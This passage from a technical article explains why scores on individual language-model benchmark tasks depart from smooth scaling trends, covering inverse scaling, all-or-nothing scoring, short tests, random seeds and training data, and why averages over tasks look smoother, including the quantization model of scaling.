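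The poster therefore repeated the Gopher analysis using the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages, and still found no correlation. Subtracting 14 percentage points from the MMLU scores, to reduce the effect of guessing, made no difference either. So the choice of scale cannot be the whole explanation. But one commenter thought the PaLM results did show a positive correlation, especially in log-odds.

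The forum test is good evidence against using a task's latest improvement to predict its next one, but much weaker evidence against forecasting single tasks in general, because two improvements measured on three models show little about the shape of a curve. The test's result also fits the curve shapes that Lourie and colleagues later described. For instance, a breakthrough task improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so its latest gain predicts its next one poorly.

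### Tasks on which larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets on which scores fell as models grew. The datasets came from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Because entrants were looking for such tasks, the collection shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains hindsight neglect, one of these tasks. The model reads about a bet and must judge whether taking it was right, given its expected value, which is the average result over many repetitions of the bet. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of losing $100 and a 20% chance of winning $50. Its expected value is a loss of $70, so the right answer is "no" even if the bettor won.

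The solved examples in the input are all correct, and in each one the bettor won if the expected value was positive and lost if it was negative. The examples therefore fit two rules, "judge by expected value" and "judge by what happened". The test question describes a bet where the two rules disagree. A larger model may be better at picking up a pattern from examples, but this lowers its score if it picks up the wrong rule.

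McKenzie and colleagues identify four potential causes of larger models doing worse on some tasks. The prompt may contain correct but misleading examples of the task. The model may repeat memorized text when the instructions ask for something else, such as a famous quotation with a different ending. It may also imitate undesirable patterns in its training data, or solve an easier task that resembles the intended one. In each case, a larger model gets better at something the test does not reward.

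*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of the 11 prize tasks fell at first as models grew, but rose again in sufficiently large models. Extrapolating the decline on those six tasks would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of change. One possible explanation is that medium-sized models can solve only an easier, distracting task, while the largest can ignore it and solve the intended one.

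How testers posed the questions also mattered. When they added a single solved example, every inverse task became U-shaped or flat. When they also had the model write out intermediate steps, many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with scale. Someone had to write suitable examples and reasoning steps for each task by hand. McKenzie and colleagues also mention tasks with the opposite pattern, where scores rise at first and then fall.

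### Inverse scaling in newer models

Newer studies still find that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers 21 models from four families, including Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. It identifies 115 such questions, called inverse problems. Their share ranged from 3.9% of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 11.3% of the questions in BoolQ. On inverse problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%.

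The study reports that this difference is very large by the usual statistical standards, but selection accounts for part of it. Anyone who searches many items for those on which small models did better will find some by chance, and the gap on those items will look large. The same pattern appeared within each of the four families, which is further evidence that the effect is real. As the study's title indicates, limiting the length of answers could reverse the ranking, so on some items the larger models' poor scores do not mean that they lacked the ability.

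*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. Their benchmark totals mostly rose with model size, but there were 375 cases of inverse scaling, in which a larger model scored lower than a smaller one on a subtask. In InternVL, a family of eight models, this happened in 207 of 6,216 comparisons (3.3%), and the rates in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families were similar. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 1.2% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

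These counts include both trivial and serious declines. A net loss of five correct answers is 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 items but only 0.45 points on one with 1,109. According to the study, the rates therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how prone each benchmark is to inverse scaling. The 375 cases came from 171 combinations of model family and subtask, and in 87% of those combinations the score both rose and fell across the family instead of declining consistently. A drop between two model sizes is therefore weak evidence that the next size will do even worse.

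Developers now also scale up how much a model reasons before it answers, and this can lower scores too. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) found that models that reason for longer can abandon reasonable initial assumptions for misleading correlations. OpenAI's o-series models resisted distracting information but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed. All the models struggled to stay focused on complex deductive tasks. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out such failures, so the tasks, like the prize datasets, do not show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

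## What makes a single task depart from the trend?

Some tasks have irregular curves because of how the test scores a model's output, and a different scoring rule or a longer test would smooth them. Other irregularities reflect what the model has or has not learned, and they remain under any method of measurement. A forecaster can often improve a poor test, but that won't help if the model itself changes abruptly.

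### All-or-nothing scoring

Testers usually mark a sum as right only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. With L = 10, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls only from 2 to 0.5.

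Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules explain most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They assumed that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The probability of the right token is e raised to minus the loss, so the score is roughly

Score ≈ exp(−L·(c/N)^a)

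where c and a are positive constants. For a long answer, the score stays near zero until (c/N)^a is small, then rises quickly. Krajewski and colleagues' formula for scores has the same shape, with compute in place of parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, the share that were fully correct jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were re-scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. But again there was a wide gap in size between the largest model and the next largest, which had only 6.7 billion parameters.

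The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which were under 1% for the small models, then 8% and 80% for the two largest. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, these scores correspond to getting under 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Accuracy per digit rises less abruptly, but it still more than doubles between the last two models. On this rough calculation, all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the jump but does not account for all of it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not really independent.

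More than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match, and the other gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those rules, since most jumps would appear under widely used rules even if the rules did not cause them.

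A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models. The jumps in their scores on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a sharp scoring rule. They knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

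A jump caused by all-or-nothing marking can reflect a real improvement for the user. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with nine of its ten digits right, so for that person the model did improve suddenly. The per-token accuracy p helps forecasters because it starts to rise before the score does, but converting p to a score magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 0.94 and the true value is 0.95, the predicted score on a ten-token answer is 54% instead of 60%, so a relative error of 1% grows to 10%.

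### Tasks that stay at chance until loss is low enough

Scoring rules do not seem to be the whole explanation, because some tasks do not improve steadily even under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found such tasks in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets.

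On eight of the twelve datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the bend remained in both. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but this does not show that the models were learning the answers, because a model can also improve its score by guessing less confidently. On a four-option question, a model that puts 70% on an arbitrary option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. Giving each option 25% lowers the score to 0.75, though the model is no better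 at identifying the correct option. The same objection could apply to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves.

Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers improves even in models that score at chance, which seems to contradict this. But Du and colleagues' probability measure starts at 25%, which suggests that it compares the four options with one another. A model may assign a higher probability to all four options without favoring the correct one. Its loss on the correct answer then falls, while that answer's share of the four options' total probability stays at 25%.

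Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks improved late because they are harder, requiring broad knowledge or several steps of calculation. The multiple-choice format alone does not seem to be the reason, since RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

A forecaster who knew the threshold could use the power law for loss to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. But the estimate is very sensitive to the exact threshold. With an irreducible loss of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, reaching a loss of 2.20 takes nearly seven times as much compute as reaching 2.25. The value of 2.2 also holds only for Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer. And if every model so far has scored at chance on a new task, those scores don't show where the threshold will be, or whether there is one.

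### The wrong answers in a multiple-choice test

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice item depends on the probability it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, they calculated the rank correlation between training compute and a family's results, where 1 means that more compute always gave a better result.

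The analysis started with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that text as a continuation of the question. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this log-likelihood had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of items. Converting the logarithm back into a probability does not change which model does better, so the rank correlations stayed the same.

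The next step divides the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the listed options, leaving out any other text, to get the correct option's share. After this step, only about 40% of items had a correlation above 0.75. The final step counts an item as right if the correct option has the largest share, and this reduced the correlations further.

The following invented item with three options shows how the wrong answers can disturb a smooth trend.

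| Model | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 1% | 36% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 5% | 3% | 50% | Right |

The probability of the correct option doubles at each step, a smooth trend that a scaling law could predict. But the medium model gets the item wrong because the probability of wrong option A rose even more. To forecast the result, one would need to predict the probabilities of all three options.

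Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that larger models generally assigned more probability to both correct and wrong options, perhaps because test writers choose plausible wrong answers and a better model of text assigns more probability to plausible answers. But among items where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude, so the probability of the correct option is a poor guide to that of the wrong ones.

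Continuous scores do not solve this problem. The Brier score, which is continuous, also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, and it followed compute no more closely than the correct option's share of the probability did. The 2023 paper's advice to use continuous measures is therefore less helpful for multiple-choice tests than it first appeared.

Part of the last drop, from share to accuracy, comes from measuring the trend with correlations. Even without noise, an item that switches cleanly from wrong to right halfway through a long series of models has a rank correlation with compute of only 0.87, and one that switches in the last tenth of the series has a correlation of 0.52. This does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which happens before the score is reduced to right or wrong.

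The medium model in the table favours a wrong option, so its failure is not just a measurement error. But the failure depends on which wrong options the test writer chose, and the model would have been right without option A. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think it may be possible to fit a scaling trend to every wrong option on every item, but they leave this to future work. The average probability of wrong options over a whole test would not be enough, because it does not show whether any one of them is more probable than the correct answer on a particular item.

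### Too few items

Even a model whose ability improves smoothly will have a jagged curve if the test is short. Suppose the items are a random sample of all the questions the test could have asked, and the model would get a share p of those questions right. Its score on n items then has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 100 items and p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 40% and 60%. For the 32 items of Novel Concepts, the standard error at the same p is almost 9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

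This also limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Someone who knew p exactly would still miss the score on a fresh 100-item test by about 4 points on average. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) found that a Llama model's accuracy began to stabilize between 250 and 500 items. By the formula, the standard error at p = 0.5 is still 3.2 points with 250 items and 2.2 with 500. With errors of that size, researchers can detect a large jump but can't distinguish a slow rise from no change.

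The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. If five questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. Tripling it is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent items.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets none of 100 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail every similar item. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a score of 0 out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

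Short tests can hide the start of a rise in accuracy. A model that gets each of ten tokens right half the time produces a fully correct answer about once in a thousand attempts, and would usually score zero on a 100-item test. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic questions, all the GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance, including the smallest. Sampling error is purely a measurement problem, and adding items reduces it. But on a test of reasonable length, it is far too small to produce a rise from 8% to 80%.

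### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Training involves random choices, such as the initial values of a model's parameters and the order in which it sees the text. The random seed fixes these choices, so changing the seed repeats the run with different ones. Because repeats are expensive, most scaling studies train one model at each size and cannot separate the effect of size from chance.

In one experiment from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, some models succeeded and others failed, and their scores formed two separate clusters.

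As the models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose that 60% of runs at a given model size score 90% on a task and the rest score 10%. A forecast of the average, 58%, would be 32 points too low for every successful run and 48 points too high for every failed one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run will perform.

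All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the runs to split into clusters. They still did so when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times was too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, while others scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, consistently scored around chance or better.

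A score near 0% is well below chance and means that those models had not learned to answer in the required format. The split therefore came largely from the format and less from knowledge of the subjects. Trouble with the format might also explain why Du and colleagues' models stayed at 25% on MMLU for so long, since a model that cannot match letters to answers can only guess. But this would not explain why RACE improved from the start.

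The losses of the 80 runs on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, with no such split. A model's loss can therefore follow the trend even when the model fails a task that other runs of the same size have learned.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct in English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" and the other moves "doesn't". Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some applied the wrong one and scored 0%.

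Luck can also make larger models look worse. As Zhao and colleagues made models wider, the average score on a counting task fell and then recovered. The dip came from a lower share of successful runs, while the average score among those runs kept rising. Changes in the share of successful runs may explain some of the inverse and U-shaped curves in larger models, though Zhao and colleagues showed the effect only in small ones.

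*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. The study used copies saved throughout ten training runs of each of five Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters). One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned it, but at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did.

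The probability of the right answer rose abruptly at the same time as the model's attention changed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after. This alone recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the jump was a real change in the model. But they mainly tested one prompt at a time, so a benchmark with many different items might improve more gradually.

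Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. Larger models succeeded more reliably on the same task, so variation between seeds may matter little for tasks that today's best models have long mastered. It could still matter for tasks at the edge of their ability, but testing this directly would require several very expensive training runs.

### What the training data contains

A model may also fall behind on a task because its training data contain too little relevant text. Krajewski and colleagues trained most of their models on a mixture of 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They then trained a second set on C4 web text alone, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations.

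The C4 models improved predictably on general questions, and the scaling formula fitted their scores about as well as before, but they performed at chance on code and mathematics. Testing them only on general questions would not have revealed this. Better tests can expose such a gap, but the model still lacks the skill.

Loss can also hide the gap. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared loss on general text with loss on correct test answers in more than 6,000 saved copies of models. The table shows two of its Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

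| Training data | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on PIQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

A model trained on educational pages and one trained on C4 have the same average loss on general text. But the first is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions, while the second is slightly better on everyday situations. *Capability Salience Vector* suggests that this happens because average loss gives every token the same weight, even though some tokens matter much more than others for a particular ability.

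Changing the type of model made much less difference. Mamba and Llama have very different internal designs, but models of about the same size, both trained on FineWeb-Edu, had similar losses on MMLU answers (2.14 for Mamba and 2.24 for Llama). Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size and training settings mattered even less.

These results concern the loss on correct answers, and similar loss does not guarantee similar accuracy. For example, Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge answers followed a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. But other studies found the same pattern in accuracy. When Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score on each of their 12 datasets. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, and score depended on loss in the same way for both.

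Some changes to the training data leave the relationship between loss and accuracy intact. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data and found that average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve against loss. The effect of a change presumably depends on how much it alters the mix of subjects and styles in the text.

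Even when models are trained on identical data, the one with the lowest pretraining loss may not perform best after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small during training. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

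## Why does averaging make the trend smoother?

Scoring rules, short tests, random seeds and gaps in the training data push scores on some tasks above their trend and others below it. These deviations partly cancel in an average. Averaging also turns sudden jumps on individual tasks into a gradual rise if the jumps happen at different scales, even when the scores have no random error.

### Deviations that cancel

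Suppose a benchmark has K tasks, and each task's score deviates from its trend. These deviations, measured in percentage points, average zero and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two tasks' deviations, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

The deviation of the average score is the sum of the K deviations divided by K. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is therefore 1/K² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². This gives

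Variance of the average = σ²[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

Suppose there are 17 tasks, as in Gadre and colleagues' main average, and σ is 6 points. If the deviations are unrelated, the variance of the average is 36/17, or about 2.1, so the average typically deviates by 1.5 points. If ρ is 0.2, it typically deviates by 3.0 points. The table shows the typical deviation of the average, in points, for other numbers of tasks.

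| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 17 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 46 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Correlated deviations cancel only partly because each has a part shared by all the tasks, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by K but does not reduce the shared part. At a correlation of 0.2, the typical deviation never falls below 2.7 points, however many tasks the benchmark has. Averaging seventeen such tasks reduces the deviation only about as much as averaging four uncorrelated ones.

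Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather has the same limit. An unusually warm season raises the temperature on most of its days, so averaging more of those days does not remove the extra warmth.

### What makes tasks deviate together

Training data can make a model deviate from the trend on several tasks at once. If a training set contains very little code, the model will do badly on all programming tasks. The answer format can have a similar effect. Of the 17 tasks in the average, eight are multiple-choice and eight require the model to produce the answer itself. A model that is unusually prone to choosing plausible wrong options could fall short on all eight multiple-choice tasks. The two versions of HellaSwag use the same 10,042 items, so their deviations are probably very closely correlated.

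In a two-step forecast, errors are also correlated across tasks because each task's predicted score depends on the same predicted loss. If the predicted loss is too low, the forecast will be too optimistic for every task that improves as loss falls.

Tasks can also depend on the same processes inside the model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each task, they recorded the model's typical internal activity when it answered correctly. Tasks with similar activity tended to improve along similar curves. A model that is late to develop a shared process may therefore fall behind on several tasks at once.

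The formula assumes that every pair of tasks has the same correlation. If the correlations differ but the tasks have equal σ, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs. Adding a near copy of an existing task raises that average, so it smooths the result less than adding an unrelated task would.

### Jumps at different scales

Now imagine twenty tasks with no random error. The score on each is zero until training compute reaches a threshold, then jumps to 100%. The thresholds are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of compute on a logarithmic scale, so each threshold is about 1.6 times the one before.

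Each time a model passes a threshold, one task jumps by 100 points and the average rises by 5. Over the whole range, the average rises by about 25 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Someone who tested only a few models, each with ten times the compute of the last, would see a nearly straight line.

The average at any level of compute is the share of the twenty thresholds that the model has passed, so the shape of its curve depends only on how the thresholds are spread. If all twenty coincided, the average would also jump from 0 to 100%, and if ten did, it would jump by 50 points there.

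With only twenty tasks, the even spacing matters a lot. Suppose each threshold fell at a random place in the range, independently of the others. Halfway through the range, each task would have a 50% chance of having jumped, so its score would have a standard deviation of 50 points. By the variance formula, the average would typically be 50/√20, or 11 points, away from the straight line. With 2,000 tasks, it would be about 1 point away. A very large set of abrupt tasks can therefore have a smooth average without even spacing, as long as the thresholds are independent.

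Tasks do not always improve independently. Gopher's score on MMLU jumped even though it is an average over 57 subjects. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the four tests that started at chance all began to improve at about the same loss, so their average would also have stayed flat and then risen.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) tested staggered jumps in a small neural network that learned 64 artificial tasks. In each task, the network received a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether two particular digits added up to an odd number, without being told which two. The losses on individual tasks dropped sharply, but at different times. The drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median task.

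In another of their experiments, each of 32 tasks combined its own rule with one that other tasks also used. The loss on one task fell partway when the network learned the task's own rule, levelled off, and fell the rest of the way when it learned the shared rule. Any other tasks that still needed the shared rule would have improved at the same moment, which would make the average less smooth.

Extrapolating an average of staggered jumps assumes that thresholds beyond the tested range are spaced like those within it. The small models' scores cannot confirm this, because they do not show where the remaining thresholds lie.

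### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth fall in a language model's loss is itself a sum of many staggered jumps. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered sequence might be one. The theory makes three assumptions:

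- A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and models learn the most useful first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
- The share of text for which a quantum is useful falls as a power law of its rank on the list. For the quantum of rank r, this share is proportional to r^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

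In the simplest version, predicting each token depends on a single quantum. The loss on that token is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that depend on a quantum ranked below n)

The power-law frequencies of all the remaining quanta add up to a share roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the reducible loss, L − a, falls as a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the reducible loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent. The individual jumps are too small to see because the model learns many quanta, most of which affect very little text.

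For training data, the theory predicts a smaller exponent, α/(α+1). The model must train on a certain number of examples of each quantum, and it takes more text to include enough examples of a rare one.

The theory also explains why some tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. The improvement is sudden when a task depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list, and gradual when it depends on quanta spread along the list.

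Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to satisfy its assumptions. The data contained 500 artificial tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. As they enlarged the networks or the training set, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while individual tasks went from unsolved to solved at different scales. This shows that staggered learning can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so when networks learn language.

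### Tests on language models

Evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, though on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

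Under the theory, a token whose prediction improves gradually must depend on many quanta. But enough small steps can add up to approximate any gradual improvement, which makes the theory hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run of each model, so some of the sudden drops could have been noise.

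"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tries to measure the frequencies of quanta, by grouping 10,000 tokens that a small model seemed to predict in similar ways. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't test it strictly. The predicted exponent corresponds to an α of 0.083, which means that halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters, compared with only 18 times as many for the α of 0.24 implied by the measured exponent.

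Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, using more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. They tracked the loss on individual tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a limited stretch and then levelled off. The loss fell early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, with the number declining approximately as a power law.

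The sum of these fitted curves matched the overall loss, but this is weak evidence, because curves that fit every token well must also fit their sum. Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test by replacing each token's drop with one standard shape and keeping only the time at which it occurred. Overall loss still fell at almost the same rate. So the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token, as it would if the curve were a sum of sudden drops at different times. The result held whether they varied training length, the amount of data or model size.

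They also found that the same token's loss fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, which makes it less likely that the drops are just noise. But an S-shaped curve fitted to a token's loss captures the largest fall and smooths over smaller ones, so the fits cannot show whether that fall was one discrete step or many small ones. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) similarly argue that breakthroughs on groups of examples are frequent during training but disappear when the loss reduces everything to one number.

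The assumption that models learn in order of usefulness seems incomplete. Minniti and colleagues found that a network trained on 64 tasks tended to learn the frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. But they argue that the order also depends on how hard a skill is, given what the network already knows. Liu and colleagues found that language models usually learned composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the simpler tasks they combine. The original theory leaves out such dependencies because it treats quanta as independent.

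The predicted exponents have also had mixed success. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can accurately predict how loss depends on the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents for model size and data as a special case of a broader theory, in which models learn quanta gradually and in parallel. We therefore cannot infer from a power law in the average loss whether models learn individual quanta suddenly.

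### What an average cannot show

The twenty tasks in the earlier example could reach their thresholds in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and every order would give the same average. Twenty tasks that all improved gradually together would give the same average too. A model with an average of 50% could have solved ten tasks completely and ten not at all, or it could get half the items right on every task.

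An average of K scores gives one equation with K unknowns. Someone who knows the average score on 17 tasks and the individual scores on 16 of them can calculate the last score, but the average alone leaves 16 scores undetermined.

A forecast of the average has the same limitation. If it is 1 point too high, the forecast for one of 17 tasks could be 17 points too high and the others exactly right. Even if the forecast of the average is exactly right, the forecast for one task could be 30 points too high and the forecast for another 30 points too low.

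If each of the twenty tasks jumps from 0% to 100%, predicting that their average will rise from 50% to 55% means predicting that the model will solve one more task. With ten tasks unsolved and no other information, each has a one in ten chance of being next.

Other models can supply some of the missing information. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which their nine models reached a fixed level of accuracy on different tasks, and found an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The order was not consistent when they instead set the threshold at a given fraction of each model's own best score. They had to score the tasks separately to find the order, because a curve of average loss does not contain it.

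### Do the published errors fit the theory?

The variance formula can be roughly checked against Gadre and colleagues' results. For the model trained on RedPajama, the root mean square of their four single-task errors is about 16%. On a task where the model gets 40% of items wrong, that is about 6 points, the value of σ used above. The formula then gives a typical error in the average of 1.5 points if the task errors are unrelated, and 3.0 points if their correlation is 0.2.

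The actual error in the average was about 1.4 points for RefinedWeb, which fits well, but only about 0.07 for C4 and 0.02 for RedPajama. If errors in the average followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an error of 0.07 or less would occur about 4% of the time, and 0.02 or less about 1% of the time. The result for C4 is even more surprising because all four of its single-task errors were larger than RedPajama's.

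The comparison is crude, partly because one of the four single tasks, OpenBook QA, is not part of the average. Gadre and colleagues also report the size of each error but not its direction, so we cannot check which errors would have cancelled. A slight tendency for tasks to err in opposite directions would have reduced the error in the average. With 17 tasks, an average correlation of −1/16 between task errors would make the errors cancel completely.

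Gadre and colleagues averaged each small model's error rates across the 17 tasks, then fitted a single curve, Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL), to the averages, instead of forecasting each task separately and averaging the forecasts. HellaSwag shows how much this can matter. If the C4 model got 30% of HellaSwag wrong, the forecast for that task missed by about 24 points. The same miss on both versions of HellaSwag would shift an average of separate task forecasts by 2.8 points, unless errors on other tasks offset it. The curve fitted directly to the average missed by only 0.07 points.

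The order of averaging and fitting matters because of γ, which controls how the curve bends. If γ were fixed at the same value for every task, ordinary least squares would give the same forecast either way. But each task's curve has its own γ, and with only six models' scores to fit three constants, one odd score can badly distort the curve. Extrapolation then magnifies the error. Averaging the scores first removes some of the irregularity before it can affect γ.

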